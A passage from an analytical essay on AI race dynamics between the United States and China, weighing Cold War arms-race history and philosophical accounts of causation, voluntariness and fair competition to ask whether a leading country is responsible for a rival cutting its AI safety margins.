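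The older studies that Trachtenberg and colleagues cite are more helpful than the interviews. A Pentagon history finished in 1981 rejected every sweeping theory, including the action-reaction cycle and a fixed Soviet plan, and found "complex patterns of mutual influence." A 1995 study for the Defense Department concluded that the Soviets responded to American advances in technology, but built so many weapons mainly because their defense industry needed steady production. One country's advances may therefore influence what a rival builds more than how much it builds. Similarly, a Chinese developer that was always going to train a larger model could decide, after seeing Claude Mythos, to make it good at finding software flaws.

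A country that watches a rival closely can also appear to be reacting to it. In *Understanding the Arms Race*, Gray (1982) granted that each superpower was "almost desperately attentive" to the other's programs, but he agreed with Wohlstetter that the term "arms race" misled as much as it informed. American officials' constant references to China are evidence of the same kind of attention.

### Two attempts at restraint

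In October 1949, two months after the first Soviet atomic test, the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, whether to begin an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The committee, which J. Robert Oppenheimer chaired, advised against it (General Advisory Committee, 1949). The members thought the weapon had a better than even chance of working within five years and could be hundreds of times as powerful as existing bombs. Six of the eight who signed wanted the United States to promise unconditionally not to build it. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted to invite other countries to make the same pledge, and expected that the United States could detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

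The majority wrote that building the hydrogen bomb would not deter the Russians from building one, and that if the Russians used it, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be an adequate reply. They never claimed that American restraint would stop the Russians, so their advice would have made sense even if Stalin paid no attention to it. They also recommended making more nuclear material and putting more work into battlefield atomic weapons. If the United States had followed this advice, Stalin would have seen it give up one weapon while expanding its supply of others. His response would have been a poor test of what a rival does when the first country really slows down.

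President Truman rejected the advice in January 1950. Andrei Sakharov, who became the leading designer of the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later a dissident, thought that accepting it would have made no difference. In his memoirs, he wrote that Stalin and his security chief, Lavrenti Beria, already understood what the weapon could do and would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. *Sakharov in His Own Words*, a review of the memoirs, notes that he felt closer to Edward Teller, the bomb's main American champion, than to Oppenheimer, which embarrassed many of his admirers. Sakharov was a young physicist at the time and didn't sit in on Stalin's decisions. He also had a reason to believe that his own work had been unavoidable. But the dates support him, because his teacher Igor Tamm received orders to help study a hydrogen bomb in June 1948, 16 months before the American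 advisers met, according to the American Institute of Physics' *From Graduate Studies to Bomb Design*.

That earlier Soviet effort owed a good deal to American work. In October 1945 the London *Times* reported a physicist's remark that a far more powerful bomb was possible, and within days Soviet intelligence had prepared a question on the subject for Niels Bohr. In the spring of 1948 the spy Klaus Fuchs handed over American ideas for the weapon, and Tamm's orders came soon afterward. Removing only Truman's decision of 1950 from this history would eliminate little of the Soviet program, but removing all the American work since 1942 would eliminate much more. Any estimate of how much of the program the United States induced must therefore specify which American actions it assumes away.

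Truman's decision may also have affected when the Soviet Union got the hydrogen bomb. The United States tested its first full hydrogen bomb in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested one of comparable design three years later. Herbert York, who had directed the weapons laboratory at Livermore, wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the advisers had been basically right. He believed Soviet scientists learned from the American explosion that there was a better approach than the one they were pursuing, and that without the test they would probably have taken longer. Soviet veterans denied that they had learned the design from the test. Still, York and Sakharov could both be right, since a country can be determined to build something and also build it sooner because a rival went first.

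Biological weapons provide a cleaner test, because the United States did stop. President Nixon renounced them in November 1969 and had the stockpile destroyed. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning them, and then enlarged its program. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked on diseases such as anthrax, smallpox and plague in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Moscow admitted to the program only in 1992.

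Soviet generals wanted the weapons, and leading biologists wanted money for modern genetics, which they could get by promising military results. Both groups had these motives whether or not the United States had a program. In Richardson's model, the American program (x) fell to zero while the Soviet program (y) grew, so the Soviet drive to arm regardless of its rival (h) must have been large.

But a government reacts to what it believes its rival is doing. Many Soviet officials assumed that the Americans had hidden their program rather than ended it, as the Soviets themselves were doing. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former American diplomat, reported that American intelligence had fed Moscow false information about continuing secret work. Historians disagree about how much this false information mattered. The treaty had no inspections that could have corrected the Soviets' mistake. The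 case is therefore strong evidence that restraint may fail when a rival can't check it, but weaker evidence about restraint a rival can see. The Soviet example is relevant to AI because a pause in training models would be hard to see from abroad.

### Is China racing toward AGI?

How much of China's effort America has caused depends on what China wants. The most direct argument that Beijing isn't racing is *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, a 2025 article by Ó hÉigeartaigh and the researcher Kristy Loke for The Wire China. They found that most of the government's influential advisers doubted that AGI was near and thought current methods would probably not be enough to reach it. The top leaders had not made AGI a national goal. They wanted AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports, so the government's main program, called AI+, promotes using AI across industry.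 Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a large state project like the one that built the atomic bomb.

Mateusz, a researcher at Convergence Analysis, reached a similar conclusion in 2025. He judged that the Communist Party treated AI as one major priority among several and cared mostly about particular applications. He also cites the journalist Garrison Lovely, who criticized the congressional commission that had called for an American "Manhattan Project" for offering no evidence that China's government was pursuing AGI to gain a decisive advantage.

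If these writers are right, an American crash program could create the rival effort it was meant to beat. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) argues that this has already begun. It says chip controls and talk of a decisive lead turned the race into a self-fulfilling prophecy, while the companies building China's best models were civilian firms with little or no connection to the military. But China's chip program began before the controls, so a self-fulfilling prophecy can't fully explain China's effort.

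The case that China is racing relies more on its companies than on the state. DeepSeek has long described AGI as its goal. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said his company was aiming beyond AGI at superintelligence. Alibaba had already committed 380 billion yuan to computing infrastructure over three years, more than the government put into its third chip fund. If China's largest firms are spending that much to pursue superintelligence, the country may be in the race whatever its leaders think of AGI, especially since the party can direct those firms.

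The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Beijing let Chinese companies give away models as strong as Kimi K3, which a government would be unlikely to allow if it expected AGI to decide the world balance of power. But MiniMax kept its code-breaking model in-house, and regulators considered keeping the most powerful future models from public release. The claim that Beijing wasn't racing is therefore weaker now than it was in 2025.

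Part of the disagreement is about what words mean. The Chinese term the Politburo used in 2023, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI such as a chatbot. "Racing" can mean trying to keep up with the best foreign models, which Chinese companies clearly do. It can also mean trying to reach a decisive technology first, and there is still little evidence that the Chinese state is doing that.

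Even if China begins a crash program, the cause won't be obvious. Its advisers doubted AGI because they thought the technology fell short, and a model that proved them wrong could change their minds whether it was American or Chinese. If the model is American, Chinese leaders will learn at the same time that AGI is feasible and that a rival may get it first, and it will be hard to separate the two effects.

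### Would American companies slow down if China did?

American companies had strong commercial reasons to hurry before any Chinese model worried them. When ChatGPT appeared, Google's managers declared a "code red" because they feared for the company's search business. OpenAI declared its own "code red" in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3. Both companies were reacting to an American rival. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke conclude that the race to AGI is real but is between American firms, which are together spending hundreds of billions of dollars on it. Mateusz likewise describes the promise of great profits as the older motive and the fear of a world under Chinese rule as a more recent one.

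DeepSeek's R1 model prompted OpenAI to move some releases forward, so some of the pressure on US companies comes from China. Those companies' lobbying about China is weak evidence of what they would do without a Chinese competitor.

China seems to matter to Anthropic, which has made its strictest safeguards depend on what its competitors do and whose chief executive wants China to join a worldwide slowdown. If Anthropic would slow down once everyone else did, then it is moving faster at least partly because of other developers. But those developers include OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI, which would still compete for the same customers if every Chinese laboratory closed.

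An outside force, most likely the American government, could still slow all the companies at once. China may therefore affect Washington's willingness to restrain the companies more than it affects their wish to hurry. President Trump's remarks about keeping the American lead suggest this, although his dislike of regulation might have led him to the same policy without China. On the available evidence, China's program probably accounts for a small share of American companies' spending, but it could account for much of the government's refusal to regulate or almost none of it.

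### Europe's delay

The European Union is a useful comparison because it faces competitive pressure from American and Chinese AI but isn't preparing for war with either country. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, places strict duties on "high-risk" uses such as hiring, credit and policing. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. It also proposed postponing the duties for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028.

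Competition was part of the reason. In 2024 Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that Europe was falling behind in technology and burdening its companies with rules. In July 2025 the leaders of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause on the EU's AI rules. The Commission refused at first, but four months later it proposed much of what they had asked for.

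The delay had other causes, though. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and the Commission gave this as its main reason. The US government was also threatening tariffs over European digital rules, which is diplomatic pressure rather than competition. Some delay would probably have happened even if no foreign company had been ahead.

The proposal barely changed the duties for the most capable general-purpose models, which had applied since August 2025 and include assessing and reducing the risk of large-scale harm. So Europe relaxed its timetable for ordinary business uses, where companies complained most, but kept most of its protection against catastrophe.

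Comparing China with Europe suggests that governments don't always loosen AI rules because of security fears. China softened its draft chatbot rules in 2023 after companies complained that nobody could comply, and Europe later did something similar without being in a military rivalry. Commercial competition could explain much of both decisions. China's travel warnings for researchers and export controls on models have no close European counterpart, so security rivalry with the United States probably explains more of those measures.

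### What would change the estimate

Better evidence about the induced share could come from several places.

| What to watch | Would raise the estimate | Would lower it |
|---|---|---|
| One country slows for domestic reasons, such as a court ruling or a power shortage | The other cuts its spending or lengthens its tests within a year or two | The other carries on after it has had time to change its plans |
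| A surprising foreign model | A government adds money or drops a test that its earlier plans included | The new program matches a plan written before the surprise |
| What the rival builds | Effort shifts to abilities with military uses and little commercial value | Effort follows customers, revenue and the supply of chips |
| Countries outside the rivalry | They keep their rules and budgets as they were | They make the same changes at the same time |
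| Internal records | Officials rejected a program before the foreign advance and approved it afterward | Officials had already approved it and used the advance to sell it |

The best evidence would come from one country slowing down for domestic reasons, if its rival could see the slowdown and believed it would last. If Chinese officials thought an American pause was a cover for secret work, as Soviet officials thought when the United States ended its biological weapons program, their continued effort would be weak evidence that China would have raced without American pressure. A technical setback that stopped laboratories everywhere would not help either, because both countries would slow down together.

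It might take less time to learn whether a country would have raced anyway than it did in the Cold War. The Soviet Union needed years to design and deploy a missile, so the weapons that Harold Brown saw arriving in the 1970s often reflected decisions from the 1960s. AI developers revise their plans every few months. If one country visibly slowed down for a year, its rival would have time to respond, although it would still spend some money on data centers and chip factories already under construction.

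## Is the first country responsible for what its rival decides to do?

Suppose historians prove that an American announcement led China to drop a safety test it would otherwise have kept. The US government could still reply that China chose to drop it.

That reply is an argument with three premises:

1. The rival could have kept its safety margin.
2. It gave up the margin freely, knowing the danger.
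3. When someone makes a free and informed choice, people who acted earlier aren't responsible for what comes of it.

If all three are true, the first country isn't responsible for the harm that follows from the rival's choice, but it may still be responsible for other harm. In the worked example above, only half of the added risk depended on B's decision, so the fact that B made its own choice can't excuse A for the other half.

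### When a free choice breaks the chain

The claim that a free choice ends earlier responsibility owes much to *Causation in the Law*, a 1959 book by the legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. They asked how ordinary people and judges pick "the cause" of a harm from everything that was necessary for it to happen. They thought that abnormal events and free human actions stand out. *Causal Judgment in Attributive and Explanatory Contexts* (Dray 1986) illustrates both with a hurricane. Where hurricanes are unheard of, people will say the storm caused the damage. But if a man knows a hurricane is coming and deliberately weakens the bracing of his neighbor's roof, they will say he caused the collapse.

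People who trace a harm back to its causes tend to stop when they reach another person's voluntary act. Hart and Honoré thought people would stop there even if the act was probable, as Summers (2018) explains in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*. This seems to help the first country, which could argue that its rival's decision to rush broke the causal chain even if that decision was predictable.

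But their rule is narrower than the third premise, because it applies only to someone who means to cause the harm or exploit the situation. A government that cuts a test to catch up doesn't mean to cause an accident. When the later act is merely careless, Hart and Honoré ask whether it was abnormal. Honoré's example, in an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, is a careless driver who injures a pedestrian, whose injury a hospital then treats wrongly. The driver may be responsible for the result unless the hospital's mistake was very unusual. Hurrying under competition isn't unusual, so a rival that caused an accident through haste might not break the chain of causation, though one that deliberately attacked someone with its AI would.

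What counts as abnormal depends on the standard of comparison, and historians also disagree about which standard to use. Dray describes a dispute over the origins of the Second World War. A.J.P. Taylor thought Hitler's prewar policies were normal for a country as strong as Germany, and blamed the other powers for neither containing nor accommodating it. Hugh Trevor-Roper applied the stricter norms of the years after Versailles and blamed Hitler. Similarly, dropping a safety test will seem normal to someone who thinks great powers always race, but abnormal to someone who expects governments to test dangerous technology.

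A careless person can be a cause of harm even when someone else commits a deliberate crime. If a neighbor promises to look after a house and forgets to lock it, and a thief takes the silver, Hart and Honoré say that the neighbor's carelessness caused the loss. The neighbor had agreed to guard against theft. The first country has made no such promise about its rival's laboratories, so anyone who uses the example against it must show that it has a duty to guard against its rival's actions for some other reason.

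Honoré's entry also describes a person who wrongfully blocks a path, so that a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal and falls in. The person who blocked the path is responsible for the fall. If a passer-by instead throws the walker in, most people would blame the passer-by. A ban on chip exports resembles blocking the path more than announcing a new model does, because the ban takes away something the rival could otherwise have bought. In the example, however, blocking the path is assumed to be wrong.

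### Giving someone a reason

The first country can also affect its rival's decision by giving it a reason to act. Honoré's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats advising, encouraging, coercing and deceiving people as ways of influencing them that resemble causing to different degrees. A man who pays an arsonist is still responsible even though the arsonist acted freely. We don't always need proof that the person would have decided differently without the influence. It can be enough that several reasons together moved the person and that the influencer supplied one of them. This could matter for AI, because nobody can measure precisely how much the first country contributed to its rival's decision.

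The comparison with arson is flawed, though, because the man who pays an arsonist wants the fire, whereas a country that pushes ahead with AI would usually prefer its rival not to hurry. Giving a rival a reason to race without asking it to is a weaker ground for blame than hiring someone to set a fire.

Some legal scholars reject Hart and Honoré's whole approach. Jane Stapleton, for example, calls judges' appeals to common sense an "empty slogan." Summers finds support in psychological experiments for both of Hart and Honoré's principles, although he thinks the principles need refining. But he thinks their theory explains how judges reason without showing that they reason well. Even if people do stop tracing blame when they reach a free choice, they may be wrong to do so.

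*Causation in the Law*, in Michael Moore's current version for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes two other tests. Under one, people are responsible for harm they could have foreseen, which would make the first country responsible for almost any predictable reaction. Under the other, they are responsible only for the kind of harm that made the act careless. Dropping a can of nitroglycerin is careless because it might explode. If it cuts someone's toe instead and he bleeds to death, his death falls outside that risk. A rival's haste would fall within the risk if the first country's push was reckless because it was likely to start a race, but not if the only thing wrong with the push was, say, that the developer had used stolen training data.

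Whichever test we use, responsibility for what others do needs some limit. Honoré points out that without one, a student's exam success would belong equally to the parents, teachers and doctors who made it possible. If OpenAI were fully responsible for everything Chinese developers did after seeing its models, it would also deserve credit for their discoveries.

### What a lagging country can do instead

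The first premise, that the rival could have kept its safety margin, is true in the sense that no foreign power runs its tests. But having an option is little comfort if the option is ruinous. A country that falls behind in AI can usually do several things besides cutting its margin:

- It can follow later, as China largely did, in Matt Sheehan's view, despite its stricter rules. Waiting would cost more if early leads compound.
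- It can copy the leader's approach, as DeepSeek did after OpenAI released o1. Copying is harder when the leader withholds a model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos.
- It can defend itself by repairing software, hiding its missiles and changing its codes, without building an equally capable model. To do this well it has to know what is vulnerable, and the companies behind the encryption warning of December 2026 named no algorithms.
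- It can bargain, by offering to slow down if the leader does too. This takes a willing partner, and President Trump showed little interest in September 2026.
- It can spend more and keep its tests as they are. Export controls make this harder for China, though companies such as Alibaba are investing heavily anyway.

Each of these has drawbacks, and a country might need several at once. But cutting the margin may gain it very little. In the worked example, B recovered only a small part of its loss by becoming less careful. The first premise is therefore usually true. It is most doubtful when a country has good reason to think that coming second would leave it defenseless.

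### Was the choice free?

According to Dray, Hart and Honoré didn't count a deliberate act as fully voluntary if the person acted under threat, because of a pressing duty, or because they had only one real choice. Courts have also made allowance for self-protection, as in the English case of *Scott v Shepard* (1773). A man threw a lighted firework into a covered market. One person threw it away to protect himself and a stallholder's goods, and another threw it again to save his own goods. It then exploded in a third man's face and put out his eye. The court held the first thrower liable because the others had acted to protect themselves.

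A rival government that hurries differs in two ways from the people in the market, though it might compare itself to them. They had seconds to react, while a government usually has months. They also removed the danger to themselves by throwing the firework away, while a government that drops a safety test exposes its own people to a new danger.

Duty is a stronger excuse for governments than for most people, because governments exist partly to protect their citizens. But duty can excuse what an official did only if it required the official to do it. Dray imagines a driver who borrows a car and promises to brake only at major intersections. His promise doesn't oblige him to run over a pedestrian. Likewise, a minister's duty to protect the country can excuse a hurried AI release only if hurrying makes the country safer.

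Dray's historical example, the Mexican War of 1846, comes from the historian Norman Graebner, who argued that Mexico could only fight or capitulate, and that national honor ruled out capitulation. The United States, as the stronger power, could increase the pressure, moderate its demands or let things drift, so Graebner placed the cause of the war entirely on the American side. His argument depends on accepting that honor ruled out giving in. A lagging AI power today has more options than Mexico had, and coming second isn't the same as surrendering territory. But Graebner's comparison of the two sides' options also counts against the leading country, which normally has more room to slow down than the country behind it.

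In his 1969 essay "Coercion," the philosopher Robert Nozick held that a threat makes someone worse off than they would be in the normal or morally expected course of events, while an offer makes them better off. An AI announcement usually isn't a threat in this sense, because the first country doesn't promise to hurt its rival unless the rival does something. Whether the announcement makes the rival worse off depends on the baseline, since the rival is worse off than it would be without the first country's AI push but may be no worse off than it would be under ordinary competition.

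In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick went further and argued that other people's actions make a choice involuntary only if those people had no right to act as they did. In his example, everyone in a community has married except one man and one woman, who can either marry each other or stay single. Nozick considered their choice voluntary because the others had a right to marry whom they liked. Olsaretti's *Freedom, Force and Choice* (1998) argues that this account contains fatal mistakes, and Wysocki's *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism* (2020) also finds that rights alone can't determine whether a choice is voluntary.

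Nozick's definition would also make the "own choice" argument circular. The first country wants to show that it isn't to blame because its rival chose freely. But on this definition, we can't know whether the rival chose freely until we know whether the first country had a right to pressure it.

Serena Olsaretti proposed another definition, on which a choice is involuntary if someone makes it because there is no acceptable alternative, judged by an objective standard of well-being. Colburn (2008), in *The Concept of Voluntariness*, explains it with Olsaretti's example of Daisy, who lives in a city surrounded by desert. Daisy is free to leave because nobody stops her, but she stays involuntarily because she would die on the journey.

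Colburn develops the definition in ways that bear on governments:

- Mistaken beliefs matter. A bank manager who opens a safe because she thinks a robber's gun is loaded acts involuntarily, even if the gun is empty. American officials who believed in the missile gap of the late 1950s could claim the same excuse. But Colburn adds that we can blame someone separately for having failed to find out the truth, and governments have intelligence agencies for that purpose.
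- Only serious harm makes an option unacceptable, though this can include harm to people whose well-being the agent treats as their own. An option doesn't become unacceptable just because another is much better. Losing a war might qualify, but losing market share wouldn't.
- People who also have another sufficient reason for an act perform it voluntarily. A government that would have cut a test for profit or prestige anyway can't say that fear made its choice involuntary.
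- The immediate choice matters more than the long-term one. Heavy drinking may kill a man, but refusing the next drink is still voluntary because one more drink probably wouldn't. In the same way, always coming second might ruin a country, but keeping a three-month test on one model rarely would.

Colburn also thinks that moral demands don't make a choice involuntary, since otherwise nobody would be responsible for doing the right thing. Olsaretti disagrees in her reply, also titled *The Concept of Voluntariness*, and argues that the moral character of the options can affect whether a choice is voluntary. If she is right, a minister who sees hurrying as the only way to protect his people might have a better excuse than Colburn would allow.

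On either view, most of the known decisions look voluntary. China softened its draft chatbot rules in 2023 partly because companies complained, and the Pentagon presented its AI strategy of January 2026 as a way to extend an existing lead. Neither government faced anything like Daisy's desert. A country that suspected a rival of reading its military messages would have a better case that its decision was forced, though changing its codes would help it more than rushing out an untested model.

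### Jim, George and the rival's plans

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against*, Smart and Williams (1973) took opposite sides on whether consequences alone make an act right or wrong. Williams described a botanist, Jim, who arrives in a South American town where a captain is about to have 20 Indians shot to discourage protest. The captain offers to free the other 19 if Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier named Pedro will kill all 20.

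Utilitarians must accept what Williams calls negative responsibility, which means that people are responsible for what they knowingly fail to prevent as well as for what they do. Williams objected that each of us is specially responsible for our own actions. In his example, a captain tells Jim that Pedro will kill twenty captives unless Jim kills one of them. If Jim refuses, Pedro still kills for his own and the captain's reasons, and the captain would be lying if he told Jim, "you leave me with no alternative."

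The first country might say the same to its rival. But Jim came to the square by accident, after the captain had planned the killings. A country that pushes ahead helps create the danger, because the induced share of its rival's response wouldn't exist if it hadn't pushed ahead. Jim is more like a country that refuses to restrain its rival by slowing down, when that rival was always going to race. His case therefore helps the first country disclaim responsibility for what comes from the rival's own drive, but helps much less with the induced share.

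Williams could answer that whose projects an act serves matters more than whether someone acted or stood by, and that a rival cuts its tests to serve its own projects. That is a fair reply about blame for the cut. But the first country's push may have changed the rival's projects, while Jim did nothing to give the captain his projects.

J.J.C. Smart, Williams's co-author, would have said that it doesn't matter whether the harm comes through someone else's decision. On his view, American officials who expect an announcement to make Chinese regulators drop a test should weigh the added risk against the announcement's benefits, even if the regulators deserve all the blame. Williams conceded that the utilitarian was probably right about what Jim should do. He also accepted that if Jim refused, the victims' relatives could truthfully tell him, "You could have prevented it."

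Williams's other example is closer to the way governments argue. George, an unemployed chemist, opposes chemical and biological weapons. An older colleague offers to get him a job researching them, and warns that if George refuses, a keener man will take it and push the research harder. Williams denied that George must accept. Americans who argue that slowing down would let a less careful China win reason like the older colleague. They count the rival's likely behavior as a reason to push ahead, so to be consistent they must also count it as a reason against pushing ahead when doing so makes the rival less careful.

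### Why the shares needn't add up

A first country might admit some responsibility but insist that its share is small because the rival's is much larger. This argument relies on what the philosopher Derek Parfit called the share-of-the-total view. As Carter explains in *Dilemmas*, the view gives two friends who together save 100 lives credit for 50 each.

Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, rejected the view that each person is responsible for an equal share of what a group brings about. In one of his cases, four people can save 100 trapped miners by standing on a platform that raises a lift. You could be one of the four, or you could go elsewhere and save 10 other people alone. On that view, you should join, because your share would be 25 lives. But a fifth person is ready to take your place, so if you join, no more miners are saved and the 10 others die. Parfit concluded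 that you should look at the difference your act makes.

Several people can each make the whole difference to a result, so the differences they make can add up to more than the total. In an example from the blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time*, someone wins a debate by two votes to one, and the debater and both judges in the majority each made the whole difference. The same is true of the risk that passes through B's decision in the worked example, because removing either A's push or B's cut would remove that risk. Blaming B for all of it therefore doesn't reduce A's responsibility. Compensation works differently, because a victim who has lost $100 shouldn't collect $100 from each of two people.

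Both countries are answerable for the risk, but B is usually more to blame for the cut. B's officials controlled the test and could study their own model, while A's officials could only guess how B would react.

Parfit also claimed that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if it makes no difference by itself. Shrader-Frechette (1987), in *Parfit and Moral Mathematics*, objected that we can't easily work out who is responsible for each act from the total effect of many. Parfit later gave up the claim in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988). The claim could matter for a small country whose program barely affects the race, but it isn't needed for the United States or China, since each is large enough to change the other's behavior alone.

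### Two excuses that can't both be complete

The American and Chinese governments each describe some of their own conduct as something the other made them do. American officials have repeatedly cited China as a reason not to adopt stricter AI rules. Chinese officials haven't publicly said that American progress forces them to cut safety tests, but they call American export controls coercion and threaten countermeasures.

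Both governments can have reasonable fears. But a government that puts all the blame on its rival implies that the rival was free to act differently. If Washington had no real choice, Beijing can't blame everything on Washington, and vice versa. If neither had a choice, nobody would be responsible for the serious danger they created. Braham and van Hees call this a responsibility void in *Voids or Fragmentation*. There is little reason to accept one here, because both countries have alternatives.

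The argument that a country's response is its own choice is inconsistent when a government applies it only to its rival. An American official might say that China's response to Claude Mythos is China's own choice, and also that China's progress leaves the United States no room to regulate AI. If a foreign advance can take away a country's choice, that applies to China as well as the United States.

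Asking who moved first rarely helps assign responsibility, because the race has no agreed starting point. A government that hurried in 2023 because of ChatGPT has had many chances since then to restore whatever it gave up to move faster, and the longer it waits, the less it can use ChatGPT's release as an excuse.

### People who made no choice

Suppose a Chinese laboratory shortens its tests after an American announcement, and its model then shuts down hospitals in Brazil. If Beijing complained to Washington, Washington could reasonably answer that China had chosen to take the risk. It couldn't reasonably give the same answer to the Brazilian patients, because they had no part in that choice and Beijing had no authority to accept the risk for them.

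Chinese citizens are in a similar position, although their first complaint is against their own government. A government's decision to hurry doesn't show that its citizens agreed, especially if it kept the decision secret or they can't vote it out. Governments do accept some risks on behalf of their people, for example when they build nuclear power plants, but even an elected government would struggle to show that its voters had accepted a risk of catastrophe that nobody explained to them.

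A defender of the first country could reply that the law sometimes excuses an earlier actor even when the victim is a bystander who never agreed to anything. Moore's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who lights a fuse to blow up a prison wall and leaves. The fuse goes out, and a stranger relights it because he wants to see an explosion. The explosion kills a guard, but under the usual rules the first man isn't the legal cause of the guard's death.

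This reply is good if the rival deliberately uses its AI to attack the hospitals. It is much weaker if the hospitals fail because of a hurried release, since the laboratory didn't intend the harm and its haste was a normal reaction to competition. The patients can then hold the Chinese laboratory responsible for releasing the model and also ask whether the United States gave reasonable weight to the danger its push created for them. It may have, if the push had large benefits or added very little risk.

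### If threats to react badly counted

The strongest objection to holding the first country responsible is that reckless governments could take advantage of it. A government could announce that it will abandon all safety testing as soon as any foreign company releases a better model, which would make its reaction easy to foresee. If countries and companies were always responsible for the reactions they could foresee, every foreign developer would be responsible for that government's recklessness, and the more reckless the government seemed, the more control it would have over everyone else. Williams saw a similar danger in utilitarianism, which lets other people's bad projects determine what a decent person must do. The same principle would also make it hard to reject Metternich's claim to supervise his neighbors.

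A utilitarian can partly avoid this by pointing out that giving in to one threat encourages others. But that answer depends on the number of future threats, and it doesn't seem to explain what is unfair about the demand.

A better answer is to hold the first country responsible only for reactions that a reasonably careful government might have in the rival's position. Such a government might well speed up its defenses after learning that a foreign model can break into its banks, but it wouldn't give up all testing to punish a foreign company for releasing a better chatbot. The first country should still prepare for an unreasonable reaction, as a driver keeps away from someone driving dangerously, but the rival would bear most of the blame for that reaction, just as the dangerous driver would for a crash.

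The line is hard to draw when a warning is partly reasonable. In its clause about competitors that lack comparable safeguards, for example, OpenAI warns them that their carelessness could lead it to relax its own. This isn't the kind of threat just described, because a competitor's better model wouldn't be enough to trigger the clause. If OpenAI did relax a safeguard, the careless competitor would share responsibility for the added risk, but OpenAI would still have to explain why it didn't keep the safeguard.

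## Is the pressure a wrong, or a loss that fair competition allows?

A country can be responsible for a rival's loss without having wronged it. If a new bakery draws customers away from an old one by selling better bread, its owner is responsible for the lost sales but hasn't wronged the old bakery. He would wrong it if he drew customers away by spreading false rumors about rats there. Anyone who blames a country for race pressure has to explain why the pressure is more like spreading those rumors than selling better bread.

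John Stuart Mill distinguished wrongs from losses in fair competition in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society could restrain people only to prevent harm to others, but that such harm did not always justify restraint. Whoever wins a post in an overcrowded profession, for example, gains from the losers' "wasted exertion" and disappointment, but he argued that the losers have no legal or moral right to be spared. He thought people in general are better off when everyone can pursue their aims without worrying about such losses. He made exceptions for winners who use fraud, treachery or force.

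The American legal philosopher Joel Feinberg made a similar distinction part of the definition of harm. Feinberg wrote that bad luck or an earthquake can defeat someone's interests, but only people can "invade" them. He came to define the kind of harm that should concern the criminal law as a setback to a person's interests that also wrongs that person. On this definition, a candidate who fails a fair examination suffers a setback but no harm. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury* gives the more painful example of a lover who falls out of love. This can change the other person's life, but we don't usually call it an injustice.

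A rival country that complains of race pressure therefore has to name a right that the pressure violates. It could plausibly cite its right to govern itself, or its people's right not to be exposed to serious danger for someone else's gain. It can't cite a right not to be outpaced, because if every country had that right, none could ever take the lead.

### The case for fair competition

Most of what the leading AI companies do looks like ordinary competition. When OpenAI released ChatGPT, Chinese internet companies lost ground, but they had no right to the customers it attracted. Mill's reason for protecting winners applies well here, because useful AI benefits many people besides its makers. Rivals can benefit too, as DeepSeek did when OpenAI's o1 showed that a new kind of model worked. A country may also build AI to defend its banks and hospitals, and a rival's unease about this is not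 by itself an injury.

The argument's weakness is that Mill defended competition because it serves the general interest, and not every contest does. Suppose candidates could improve their marks by using equipment that might burn down the examination hall. The fact that examinations have losers would not justify the fire. Mill also said that some conflicts of interest arise from "bad social institutions," so even someone who wins fairly may have won a contest that society ought to redesign.

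The means matter too, because a company's better model is easier to defend as fair competition than a government's ban on chip exports, which holds rivals back. Mill objected to measures that make a product hard to obtain, such as the ban on importing opium into China, because they interfere with the buyer's liberty. But he accepted precautions for poisons, which have both innocent and criminal uses, as AI chips do, and he suggested that sellers record each buyer's name and purpose. Mill was writing about how a society should treat its own members, though, and even committed free traders usually accept embargoes on arms. Washington therefore has to defend its chip ban on grounds of security.

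Mill's exceptions also apply to the country that is behind. If Chinese companies did use thousands of fraudulent accounts to copy Anthropic's models, as Anthropic alleges, they can't appeal to fair competition either.

### A loss for everyone, with nobody to blame

Many economists would start by separating the race's effects that work through prices from those that don't, without asking who is guilty. Suppose the old bakery sells 1,000 loaves a week and has to cut its price from $4 to $3 when the new one opens. If it still sells 1,000 loaves, it takes in $1,000 less a week, and its customers save $1,000. Economists call this a pecuniary externality and usually see no need to correct it, because one person's loss is another's gain. The same is true when American companies buy so many chips that Chinese companies have to pay more, since the chip makers collect the difference.

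Smoke from a factory is different because nobody gains what the neighbors lose. Race pressure has both kinds of effect, as the worked example above shows. A's push cuts B's chance of a safe victory from 32% to 18%, a loss of 14 percentage points. A's own chance of a safe victory rises from 36% to 42%, so six of those points pass from B to A, as in any contest. The other eight become added risk of catastrophe, which benefits nobody. A defender of fair competition can justify the six-point transfer by saying that somebody has to lose, but that argument doesn't justify the added risk.

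In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, Frank (2005) explains why competitors would give up something they value for a contest that leaves them all worse off. He asks readers to choose between a 4,000-square-foot house where others have 6,000 square feet and a 3,000-square-foot house where others have 2,000. Most people choose the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks of vacation where others have six and two weeks where others have one, most choose the four weeks. People care more about how their houses compare with others' than about how their vacations do, so they work too much and spend too much on houses.

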